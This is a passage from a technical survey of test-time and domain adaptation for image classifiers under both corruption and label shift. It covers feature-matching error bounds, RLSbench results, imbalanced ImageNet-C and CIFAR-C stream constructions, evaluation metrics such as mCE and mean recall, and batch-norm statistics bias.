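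Severe corruption also makes weighting difficult. No clean training photograph looks like one covered in heavy impulse noise, so $p_s(x)$ is zero for the noisy image and the weight $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is infinite. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) call weighting useless when the training and test images don't overlap. Adaptation methods therefore usually try to make the network's internal features for test images resemble those for training images. Batch-norm adaptation does part of this by matching the mean and variance of each channel. Schneider and colleagues argue from its success on ImageNet-C that corrupted images still contain the features a network relies on.

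### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Unlabelled test images reveal only the overall mixture

$$p_t(x) = \sum_y p_t(y)\,p_t(x|y)$$

If both the class frequencies and the appearance of each class can change, many combinations of the two give the same mixture of images. A run of blurry pictures that look like foxes may mean that foxes have become more common, or that blur has made deer look like foxes.

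Even if only one factor has changed, the images may not show which. Take the classifier trained with 10% of class +1, whose boundary is at 1.10. Suppose the unlabelled test measurements now follow a mixture of 90% from the normal distribution centred on +1 and 10% from the one centred on −1. The two assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Share of class +1 in the test data | Accuracy of the classifier |
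|---|---|---|
| Label shift: $p(x\mid y)$ is unchanged | 90% | 51% |
| Covariate shift: $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged | about 43% | about 80% |

Both rows fit the same training data and the same unlabelled test data. More unlabelled measurements would not distinguish between them, because both rows have the same mixture.

This is a numerical case of an example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The paper also proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on test data can be determined only if the training data, the unlabelled test data and the assumed kind of shift together determine $p_t(y|x)$ uniquely. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or unstated.

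Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed shifts in both factors only for completeness. They wrote that researchers usually ignore such shifts because they are rarer and, above all, because "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The problem is still impossible to solve without further assumptions, but several assumptions make it solvable.

If the corruption is a known blur that an engineer can reproduce, she can apply it to the labelled training images to get the new $p(x|y)$ for every class. Only the class frequencies are then unknown, so the problem is ordinary label shift between two blurred datasets. Solving it still requires the blurred classes to look different enough from each other. If the blur makes foxes and badgers identical, no amount of data is enough to estimate how many there are of each.

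Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a different assumption, sparse joint shift. The class frequencies and a few input features may change, but the other features must keep the same distribution given the class and the changed features. Their example is a company whose rate of customer loss rises in some states and falls in others, while departing customers within each state behave as before. They prove that unlabelled data then determine the shift if the stable features distinguish the classes well enough. This condition can fail if more than half the features may change.

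On real datasets with natural shifts, their method cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) later identified issues that might affect the estimation methods and suggested improvements. The sparsity assumption seems to fit blurred photographs poorly, because blur changes nearly every pixel.

### Matching features when class frequencies differ

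Many domain adaptation methods adapt a model from labelled training data to unlabelled test data by trying to make the features of the two datasets indistinguishable. A domain-adversarial network uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell training features from test features. The main network learns both to classify the training images and to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart.

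Adversarial training is meant to give the training and test features the same distribution, so that a classifier that works on the training features should also work on the test features. Wu and colleagues trace this reasoning to an upper bound on test error with three terms. Adversarial training reduces the first two, which are the training error and the distance between the feature distributions. It can increase the third, which depends on the unseen test labels, and always does when class frequencies differ between the training and test data.

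Only a few lines of algebra are needed to show this. The total variation distance between two class distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

This is the share of images that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class, and let $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rates on training and test data.

1. If the features have the same distribution in training and test, so do the predictions computed from them. Call this shared distribution of predicted classes $q$.
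2. For any group of classes $A$, the true share of $A$ can exceed its predicted share only through images that belong to $A$ and get a prediction outside it. All of these are errors. The difference between true and predicted shares is therefore at most the error rate, which gives $\mathrm{TV}(p_s(y),q) \le \varepsilon_s$ and $\mathrm{TV}(p_t(y),q) \le \varepsilon_t$.
3. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so

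$$\mathrm{TV}(p_s(y),p_t(y)) \le \mathrm{TV}(p_s(y),q) + \mathrm{TV}(q,p_t(y)) \le \varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t$$

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives this proof for two classes, with two groups of people in place of training and test data. The argument works for any number of classes.

Suppose a training set has 50% deer and 50% foxes, while the test stream has 80% deer and 20% foxes. The total variation distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$, so the training and test error rates must add up to at least 30%. If the classifier makes no errors in training, it predicts deer for half of the training images and therefore for half of the test images. At least 30% of the test images are therefore deer labelled as foxes. Recall is at most 62.5% for deer, although it could be 100% for foxes.

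The classifier could instead predict deer for 65% of the images in both sets, but it would then misclassify at least 15% of each set. Whatever percentage it predicts, the two error rates add up to at least 30%. Without the matching, a classifier that recognised every animal would make no errors in either set.

The bound can be much larger. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of images of fifty species receives only images of deer and foxes, each with at least a 2% share, the distance is 0.96. The bound also applies to changes within a single stream. In the less steady camera trap described earlier, the distance between consecutive months' mixes averaged about 0.39. If a method matched each month's features exactly to the previous month's, its error rates for the two months would add up to at least 39% on average.

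Real methods match features only approximately. Adding the remaining difference between predictions to step 3 gives

$$\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t \ge \mathrm{TV}(p_s(y),p_t(y)) - \mathrm{TV}(p_s(z),p_t(z))$$

where $z$ stands for the features. In the deer example, a classifier with no errors in either set needs features that differ by at least 0.3. A method that reduces the difference to 0.1 forces at least 20% error. Some of the difference that an adversarial network tries to remove is the real change in the number of deer.

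Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, published a related bound that uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, this is

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2 (p(y)/m(y))$. Their bound is

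$$\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_s(y),p_t(y)) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_s(z),p_t(z))\Big)^2$$

It applies when there are two classes, the image fully determines the label, the prediction depends on the image only through the features, and the class distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any number of classes and to images that do not fully determine the label.

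In the deer example with exact matching, the Jensen-Shannon bound is only about 3.7%, while the total variation bound is 30%. Zhao and colleagues say their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

They also show that matching can fail even when the class frequencies are equal. In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A rule that assigns class 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both sets correctly. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input makes the two sets match perfectly, since both then fill the interval from 0 to 1, but their classes are reversed. Any prediction is then right for one set and wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

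In experiments with three sets of digit images, Zhao and colleagues saw the test accuracy of a domain-adversarial network rise within ten iterations, then slowly decline while training accuracy kept improving. The sets had different class frequencies, so the decline is consistent with the bound. But the digits also looked different from set to set, and a wrong alignment like the one in the example could have contributed.

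A better aim is to match the features within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift: $p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y)$ for every class, even though the images themselves may look different. For a dirty camera trap, it would mean that the network's features no longer reflect the blur but still reflect the larger number of deer. The overall feature distribution should then match a reweighted version of the training features:

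$$p_t(z) = \sum_y \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,p_s(z,y)$$

In the 50/50 to 80/20 example, each training deer counts 1.6 times and each training fox 0.4 times. Satisfying this equation guarantees a match within each class if the features separate the classes perfectly in both sets, but not in general. The equation also requires the test class frequencies, which have to come from unlabelled images.

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating those frequencies exactly by requiring only that no feature value is more than $1+\beta$ times as common in the test data as in training. In the deer example, $\beta = 0.6$ is large enough to allow a perfect classifier. However, the method can still place deer where foxes should be, and too large a $\beta$ weakens the guarantee when the classifier has training errors.

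Requiring both kinds of match at once is worse than either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), another paper on fairness, proves that features which match both overall and within each class lose all predictive signal when the class frequencies differ. For two classes, if $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the training and test shares of class 1, subtracting the two mixtures gives

$$p_s(z)-p_t(z) = (\pi_s-\pi_t)\big(p(z|1)-p(z|0)\big)$$

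When the left side is zero and the shares differ, $p(z|1)$ must equal $p(z|0)$. The features of deer and foxes are then identical.

### RLSbench: domain adaptation methods under both shifts

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these tests, *RLSbench*, which compared 13 domain adaptation methods under "relaxed label shift", in which class frequencies can change freely and the appearance of each class changes to a limited extent. They point out that even disease outbreaks, a standard example of label shift, rarely satisfy the strict assumption. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, treatments, the ages of patients and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases.

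RLSbench contains 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The image sets include CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, as well as photographs paired with sketches, satellite images from different regions and tissue images from different hospitals. Together they provide 56 pairs of training and test sets, most of which originally had similar class frequencies. Garg and colleagues left the training frequencies alone and drew new test frequencies at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one:

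$$p_t(y) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\beta), \qquad \beta_y = \alpha\, p_{t,0}(y)$$

Here $p_{t,0}(y)$ is the original share of the class in the test set. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the class proportions more uneven. They used values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, plus the original proportions, with two random draws for each. This gave 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

The baseline was a source-only model, trained on the labelled source data with no adaptation. With the original frequencies or mild shifts, the adaptation methods often beat it. At $\alpha = 1$ and 0.5, all of them got worse on the image datasets, and at 0.5 the popular methods fell below the source-only model, with one exception. Those that fell below it included:

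- domain-adversarial networks, both the basic version (DANN) and one that also gives the discriminator the class predictions (CDANN)
- FixMatch, which trains on its own confident pseudo-labels
- batch-norm adaptation and TENT

The exception was Noisy Student, which also trains on pseudo-labels. Methods designed for changing class frequencies also had this problem. The reweighted domain-adversarial networks of Tachet des Combes and colleagues did better than the unweighted versions but often did worse than the source-only model under severe shift.

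The feature-matching bound explains why adversarial networks are vulnerable, but it does not directly cover FixMatch, which does not match features. RLSbench therefore suggests that the problem extends beyond methods that match features.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to the existing methods. Re-sampling balances the classes in the training data and, before each pass through the data, balances the test images using the model's current pseudo-labels. If the pseudo-labels were all correct, both sets would have equal class shares during adaptation, and the lower bound from feature matching would drop to zero. Re-weighting, applied after training, estimates the true class frequencies in the test data and uses them in the prior-correction formula, with equal class shares for training.

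Together, the two corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class frequencies shifted a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same. On image data, both corrections helped under severe shift. When the shift was small, re-weighting slightly hurt batch-norm adaptation, TENT and Noisy Student, probably because errors in the estimated frequencies outweighed the benefit of correcting for such a small shift. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrections took batch-norm adaptation and TENT from below the source-only model to often being the best methods. The way these methods handle changed images was evidently useful once the class frequencies were corrected for.

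The re-weighting step uses estimators that assume strict label shift, an assumption RLSbench violates by design. The estimators still helped, but accuracy remained below what the same models achieved with the true class frequencies in the test data. Their performance also depended on how the images had changed, and Garg and colleagues left the theory of that dependence to future work.

Some later research addresses the same combination of shifts in models that adapt during deployment. Jang and Chung's 2024 method refines an adapted model's predictions to account for the class mix, and Weerasinghe and colleagues build logit adjustment into the adaptation.

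## How corrupted test sets are given imbalanced classes, and how errors are scored

RLSbench changes the class proportions of a whole test set. When a model adapts during deployment, the order of the images also matters, because batch-norm adaptation computes its statistics from one batch at a time, and two streams with the same overall class proportions can produce very different batches. Researchers make CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C imbalanced by discarding, repeating or reordering images, which create different kinds of shift.

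### Long-tailed test sets

Jang and Chung make CIFAR-10-C long-tailed by keeping $n_k$ images of class $k$:

$$n_k = n\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{k/(K-1)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the most common class, $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio. With $n = 1000$, $\rho = 100$ and ten classes, each class has about 60% as many images as the one before it. Rounded down, the counts are:

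| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 599 | 359 | 215 | 129 | 77 | 46 | 27 | 16 | 10 |

That makes about 2,480 images, a quarter of the original 10,000. The three largest classes hold 79% of the smaller set, and the five smallest hold 7%. The total variation distance between these class shares and equal shares is 0.49.

Replacing the exponent with $(K-1-k)/(K-1)$ reverses the order, so that class 9 has 1,000 images and class 0 has ten. For a model trained on balanced classes, both orders are equally far from the class proportions in training. Comparing results on the two orders shows whether an error is tied to a particular class or to whichever class is common.

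Class order matters more when the training set is also long-tailed. Park and colleagues trained on sets with imbalance ratios of 100 (CIFAR) and 256 (ImageNet), then tested on seven class mixes: one uniform, and a forward and a reversed mix at each ratio of 10, 25 and 50. A higher ratio brings a forward set closer to the training mix and moves a reversed set further from it. A test set's imbalance ratio therefore doesn't measure label shift, and even the uniform set is shifted for these models.

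Long-tailed sets work less well with many classes. ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class, so if the most common class keeps all of them, a ratio of 50 leaves the rarest class with one. Random batches also show little of the imbalance. In the ten-class set above, a random batch of 64 contains about 26 images of the most common class. With 1,000 classes and the same ratio of 100, the most common class makes up 0.46% of the images, or 0.3 images per batch. A batch then contains about 60 different classes on average, compared with 62 for a balanced set.

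About 91% of the batch's images come from the more common half of the classes, which could matter if those classes look alike. But no single class dominates, so Jang and Chung constructed the test sets for CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C differently.

### Streams dominated by one class at a time

In this construction the stream consists of $K$ subsets, one for each class. In subset $k$, class $k$ has a share of $p_{\max}$ and every other class has a share of $p_{\min}$. The imbalance ratio is $\mathrm{IR} = p_{\max}/p_{\min}$. The shares must add up to one, so $p_{\max} + (K-1)\,p_{\min} = 1$, which gives

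$$p_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{IR}}{\mathrm{IR} + K - 1}$$

The same ratio therefore means different things on different benchmarks. An IR of 5,000 gives the dominant class 99.8% of the images when there are ten classes, but 83% when there are 1,000. These are the ratios that Jang and Chung used, apart from 1:

| Benchmark | Classes | IR and share of the dominant class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 20: 69%; 50: 85%; 5,000: 99.8% |
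| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 200: 67%; 500: 83%; 50,000: 99.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 1,000: 50%; 5,000: 83%; 500,000: 99.8% |

IR also can't be compared with $\rho$. With ten classes, an IR of 100 gives the dominant class 92% of a subset, while a $\rho$ of 100 gives the most common class 40% of the test set.

*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) uses ratios of 1, 333, 1,000, 3,000 and 500,000 on ImageNet-C. Under the formula, these give dominant shares of 0.1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99.8%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) goes up to an infinite ratio, at which each stretch of the stream contains only one class.

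Each class dominates one subset, and the subsets are the same size, so every class makes up an equal share of the whole stream. A frozen classifier should then have the same accuracy at every imbalance ratio, apart from sampling error. Jang and Chung's frozen model stays between 41.4% and 41.5% on CIFAR-100-C as the ratio rises from 1 to 50,000. If an adapted model gets worse as the ratio rises, the adaptation must be the cause.

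The construction also affects what recall measures. A fraction $p_{\max}$ of each class's images falls in the subset that the class dominates. When $p_{\max}$ is 99.8%, recall for deer over the whole stream is measured almost entirely on stretches full of deer, so it would not show whether the adapted model misses a lone deer among foxes.

### Dirichlet-ordered, subset and head-tail streams

Dirichlet ordering keeps all the images and changes only when they arrive. The usual procedure divides the stream into $T$ slots, draws a set of slot shares for each class from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to $\delta$, and spreads the images of the class over the slots in those proportions. (RLSbench instead uses this distribution to change the class totals.)

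A small $\delta$ concentrates each class in a few slots. With $T$ slots, two images of the same class land in the same slot with probability $(\delta+1)/(T\delta+1)$. For ten slots, this probability is 11% when $\delta = 10$ and 55% when $\delta = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on Dirichlet-ordered streams and on an extreme version in which the classes arrive separately.

Simulating a camera trap that photographs only deer and foxes requires a different construction, because the other 48 species never appear. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) includes a stream of this type, with 50 ImageNet classes present and 950 absent. Recall is undefined for an absent class, so the mean can include only the classes present. Labelling a deer as an absent species still counts as an error, but only by lowering the recall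 for deer.

Most of their experiments use a milder head-tail stream. For each corruption, they draw 100 images from each of 50 head classes and one image from each of the 950 tail classes. The total is 5,950 images, and the head classes hold 84% of them. Variants of the stream change how long the imbalance lasts:

- With fixed skew, the sizes stay the same but the 50 head classes change with each corruption.
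- With dynamic skew, the number of head classes changes too, and a head class has between 25 and 250 images for each image of a tail class.
- With persistent skew, the same 50 classes dominate throughout five passes over all 15 corruptions, about 446,000 images in total.

Persistent skew mainly tests for errors that build up in the model's parameters.

The next table compares the constructions for random batches of 64. In the one-class stream, the batch comes from a single subset.

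| Construction | Class shares over the whole stream | Typical batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, 10 classes, ρ = 100 | From 40% down to 0.4% | 26 images of the most common class |
| Long-tailed, 1,000 classes, ρ = 100 | From 0.46% down to 0.005% | About 60 different classes |
| One class at a time, 1,000 classes, IR = 5,000 | Equal | 53 images of one class |
| Head-tail, 50 of 1,000 classes | 84% in the head classes | 54 images spread over the head classes |
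| Subset, 50 of 1,000 classes | 100% in the 50 classes | 64 images spread over the 50 classes |

A single class makes up 83% of the images in the one-class stream, while dozens of classes together make up 84% of those in the head-tail stream. Despite these similar shares, the mean of a channel that responds to antlers would be far more distorted in the one-class stream.

### Accuracy, recall and the confusion matrix

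Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. On an imbalanced set, it can be high even when a classifier fails completely on rare classes. For example, a classifier with 90% recall on the five most common classes of the ten-class set above and 0% on the other five has an accuracy of 83.6%. A classifier with 70% recall on every class scores lower, at 70%.

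Mean per-class recall gives each class the same weight:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_y r_y$$

Mean recall is one minus the balanced error that Menon and colleagues used. The first classifier scores 45% and the second 70%. But mean recall hides false alarms. Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 deer and 10 badgers, and a classifier recognises 950 of the deer and 9 of the badgers but labels the other 50 deer as badgers. Its mean recall is 92.5%, yet only 9 of the 59 pictures it labels as badgers show a badger.

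The confusion matrix shows which classes receive the errors. Each row adds up to one, so the matrix doesn't show how many images each row represents. Jang and Chung mark pairs of classes with a confusion rate above 11%. Reaching that rate takes more than 110 images misclassified as the same wrong class in a class of 1,000, but only two in a class of ten. A matrix for an imbalanced set is much easier to interpret with the class counts next to it.

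None of these scores shows whether adaptation has damaged the model for later use, so Amar and Lindenbaum also test the adapted model on clean images after the stream ends. They count a run as collapsed if the error on these clean images exceeds 95%.

### Mean corruption error

Averages over corruptions have a different problem, which is that some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich's solution, set out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), is to divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

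$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

A lower mean corruption error is better, and a model as bad as AlexNet scores 100%. Suppose there are only two corruptions, noise and brightness, and AlexNet gets 90% of the noisy images and 50% of the bright ones wrong. One model has error rates of 60% on noise and 40% on brightness, and another has 70% and 30%. Both have an average error of 50%, but their mean corruption errors are 73.3% and 68.9%. The second model does better because reducing the error rate on brightness by one point lowers the score almost twice as much as doing so on noise.

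The mean corruption error (mCE) depends on AlexNet's error rates as well as the model's. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports top-1 accuracy with the mCE.

A low mCE may also just mean that the model is good on clean images. The relative corruption error removes this effect by subtracting the clean error rate from each corrupted one, for both the model and AlexNet:

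$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this relative score changed negligibly from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet models. The score can favor a model that is already poor on clean images, because such a model has less accuracy to lose.

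The main weakness of mCE for label shift is that it contains no information about classes. Standard mCE uses a balanced test set, and adapting it to a skewed one would require AlexNet's errors on the same skewed set. Park et al. and Jang and Chung instead average top-1 accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

### Accuracy on the test mix or equal recall

Correcting for the test class shares usually raises accuracy on the test mix and lowers the recall of rare classes, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the score used. In the one-dimensional example with a 10/90 mix, the correction moves the boundary from 0 to 1.10, which raises accuracy from 84.1% to 93.0% and lowers mean recall from 84.1% to 72.1%.

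Overall accuracy on the test set is the natural goal if all errors are equally serious and the test set has the same class proportions as the images seen in deployment. For example, an ecologist who has to correct every wrong label by hand wants as few errors as possible, and her workload doesn't depend on which species they involve.

Equal recall makes more sense if the camera was put up to record the rare species. It also suits a classifier that will be used at many sites with unknown class mixes, since equal recalls give the same accuracy at every site. Equal recall also makes sense on benchmarks, where the class mix is often arbitrary. For example, the ratio of 100 and the choice of airplanes as the most common class don't come from camera trap data.

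Medicine has the same conflict, because the prevalence of a disease varies between hospitals and a missed case usually costs more than a false alarm. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that comparing accuracies measured at different prevalences is generally not meaningful. They recommend stating the prevalence and the costs explicitly. One of their scores is a version of net benefit:

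$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1-y_i}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. A correctly identified case counts 1 and a correctly cleared patient counts $c/(1-c)$. With $c = 0.1$ this is 1/9, so missing one case is as bad as nine false alarms.

If class +1 in the one-dimensional example is the disease, with a prevalence of 10%, the boundary at 1.10 has a net benefit of 0.144 and the boundary at 0 has 0.168, out of a possible 0.2, so the less accurate boundary is better by this measure. Whenever $c$ equals the prevalence, net benefit is proportional to mean recall. With two classes, choosing mean recall therefore means assuming that errors on the rare class are worse in exact proportion to its rarity. That may be roughly right for a disease, but there is no general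 reason to assume it.

Flores and colleagues also deal with uncertain prevalence. An expert gives a lower and an upper bound on the prevalence, and the score is the average net benefit over that range, with the predictions corrected for each prevalence. The average is uniform in log odds, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

They applied this approach to predictions of in-hospital death in the public part of eICU, an intensive-care dataset. Raw accuracy differed between African American and Caucasian patients, but this difference came entirely from the groups' different death rates. When they compared the groups at equal death rates, the predictions were consistently worse for African American patients. The sample is too small to draw conclusions about the full dataset, but it shows how a difference in class mix can hide a difference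 in recognition.

Giving each kind of error its own penalty is harder with many classes, since ten classes allow 90 kinds of error and 1,000 allow 999,000. Reporting both accuracy on the test mix and mean recall is a reasonable compromise for image benchmarks.

### The four-cell comparison

To separate the effects of corruption and label shift, an experiment needs clean and corrupted images, each with matched and shifted class shares. "Matched" means the same shares as in training. The one-dimensional example gives these accuracies, in per cent, for a frozen classifier trained on the 10/90 mix:

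| | Matched classes (10/90) | Shifted classes (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean measurements (variance 1) | 93.0 | 72.1 |
| Noisy measurements (variance 4) | 81.6 | 66.7 |

Noise alone causes a loss of 11.4 points, and label shift alone causes a loss of 20.9. Together they cause a loss of 26.3 points, less than the sum of 32.3. An experiment with only the first and last cells could not show how much each shift contributed or that the two losses overlap.

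Running an adapted model in the same four cells gives eight accuracies. In each cell, the gain from adaptation is the adapted accuracy minus the frozen accuracy. Subtracting the frozen accuracy removes changes that come merely from counting some classes more than others. The effect of label shift on adaptation to corrupted images is then

$$\big(A^{\text{adapted}} - A^{\text{frozen}}\big)_{\text{corrupted, shifted}} - \big(A^{\text{adapted}} - A^{\text{frozen}}\big)_{\text{corrupted, matched}}$$

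In Jang and Chung's results on CIFAR-10-C, batch-norm adaptation gains 13.5 points with balanced classes and loses 4.4 points at $\rho = 100$, so the imbalance changes the benefit of adaptation by −17.9 points. Testing on clean images, with both balanced and imbalanced classes, shows whether adaptation does harm even when there is no corruption to correct.

Studies of adaptation often leave out tests on clean images. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tests a vision transformer on streams of 5,000 clean ImageNet images with imbalance ratios of 1, 10 and 100. Its adaptation method changed accuracy by less than half a point even at a ratio of 100. This is a mild test of imbalance within a single batch, since the most common class has only about 23 of the 5,000 images.

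The test conditions being compared should differ only in the intended way, but the number and order of images can differ too. The long-tailed CIFAR-10-C set has about 2,480 images, so an adapted model makes a quarter as many updates on it as on the full balanced set. A fair balanced control would have about 248 images per class. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains on a CIFAR-10 set in which five classes keep only 10% of their images, then compares a test stream with the same imbalance against a nearly uniform one. The nearly uniform stream is the one shifted relative to the training set. Classes also follow one another in different patterns in the two streams, so the comparison does not isolate the change in class shares.

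### Small classes and repeated images

An imbalanced test set has few images of exactly the classes whose recall is most in doubt. If a class has $n$ images and a recall of $r$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For a recall of 50%, the margin of error is 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 31 with ten. The formula is only approximate for such small classes, and it wrongly gives a margin of zero when all ten predictions are right. The Wilson interval, a better formula, gives a range of 72% to 100% in that case.

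This uncertainty also affects mean recall. If every class in the ten-class set has 80% recall, the margin of error is 1.6 points for accuracy and 3.9 points for mean recall. The two smallest classes, with 26 images between them, account for almost two thirds of the variance in mean recall.

If all 15 corrupted copies of a test set use the same ten photographs of a class, the 150 results are not independent, because a badger half hidden behind a tree is hard to recognise in every copy. Averaging over the corruptions therefore gives a less reliable estimate than 150 different photographs would. Repeating a run with new random seeds doesn't fix this unless each run also selects new photographs. The small error margins in result tables often describe only the variation between runs. Rotating the classes through the tail positions is better, because each class then has many images in at least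 some runs.

Some test sets need more images than the benchmark has. Jang and Chung's ImageNet-C stream has 1,000 subsets of 100 images for each corruption, or 100,000 in total, but only 50,000 exist, so images have to repeat. Amar and Lindenbaum draw 100 images with replacement from the 50 available for each head class, which gives about 43 different images on average, some of them repeated many times. For a recall of 50%, treating the draws as independent gives a margin of error of 10 points, but the correct margin is about 17.

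Repetition also affects adaptation, because the model may update on an image and then receive it again. In the persistent-skew stream, each head class supplies 7,500 images drawn from 750 different corrupted ones, so each appears about ten times on average. Improvement in later passes could partly come from having already adapted to the same images. Comparing two methods on the same stream is safer than relying on their absolute scores, although one method may still benefit more from the repeats.

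### Averages over corruptions and single severities

Average accuracy across corruptions can rise even when accuracy on some of them falls sharply. Huang and colleagues report that DPE, a method that adjusts CLIP's internal representation of each class during the stream, raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 27.7%. It improved accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions but cut it roughly in half on the other three, which are all kinds of noise. On Gaussian noise, for example, accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.8%. The average would therefore mislead someone using a noisy low-light camera.

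The choice of corruptions also determines how much each kind of robustness counts in the average error. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping if networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. A benchmark with several overlapping corruptions in effect counts the same ability several times. On ImageNet-C, noise and blur make up almost half of the average.

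Averages over class mixes have the same problem. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT averaged 4.1 points above the frozen classifier over Park and colleagues' seven mixes, but scored 13.6 points below it on the most strongly reversed mix. Even an average over repeated runs can be misleading. In one of Amar and Lindenbaum's tests, the error on clean images after adaptation averaged 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 40.6. Two of the three runs had collapsed, and the figures fit errors near 100% for those two and near 30% for the third, so no run was close to the average.

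Many studies report only the highest severity, 5. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) does so on ImageNet-C, citing earlier work as precedent, and so do Jang and Chung. Park and colleagues use severity 5 for the CIFAR sets but 3 for ImageNet-C, so differences between their benchmarks partly reflect severity. The choice of severity greatly affects accuracy. A frozen ResNet-50 labels 39.8% of images correctly at severity 3 in *Adapt in the Wild*, but only 18.0% at severity 5 in Jang and Chung's tests.

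Whether adaptation is worthwhile under label shift can also depend on corruption severity. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's balanced tests on CIFAR-10-C, batch-norm adaptation gained 3.5 points at severity 1 and 23.1 points at severity 5. If an uneven class mix lowered the adapted model's score by 10 points at both severities, adaptation would still gain 13 points at severity 5 but would lose more than 6 at severity 1.

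## How recomputing normalization statistics creates errors

Batch-norm adaptation helps most when corruption is severe, but the large gains were measured on test sets with balanced classes. When the classes in a batch are imbalanced, adaptation can lose more accuracy than it recovers, because the mean it subtracts depends on those classes as well as on the corruption.

### What the batch mean contains

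Take one channel of a normalization layer. Let $m_y$ be its average activation on clean images of class $y$, and suppose that corruption adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every image. If class $j$ has a share $p_B(j)$ of the batch, the batch mean is

$$\mu_B = \Delta + \sum_j p_B(j)\,m_j$$

A corrupted image of class $y$ has an average activation of $m_y + \Delta$. Subtracting the batch mean cancels $\Delta$ and leaves $m_y - \sum_j p_B(j)\,m_j$. In training, the layer subtracted $\sum_j p_s(j)\,m_j$ instead. The activation therefore differs from what the later layers learned to expect by

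$$\sum_j \big(p_s(j) - p_B(j)\big)\,m_j$$

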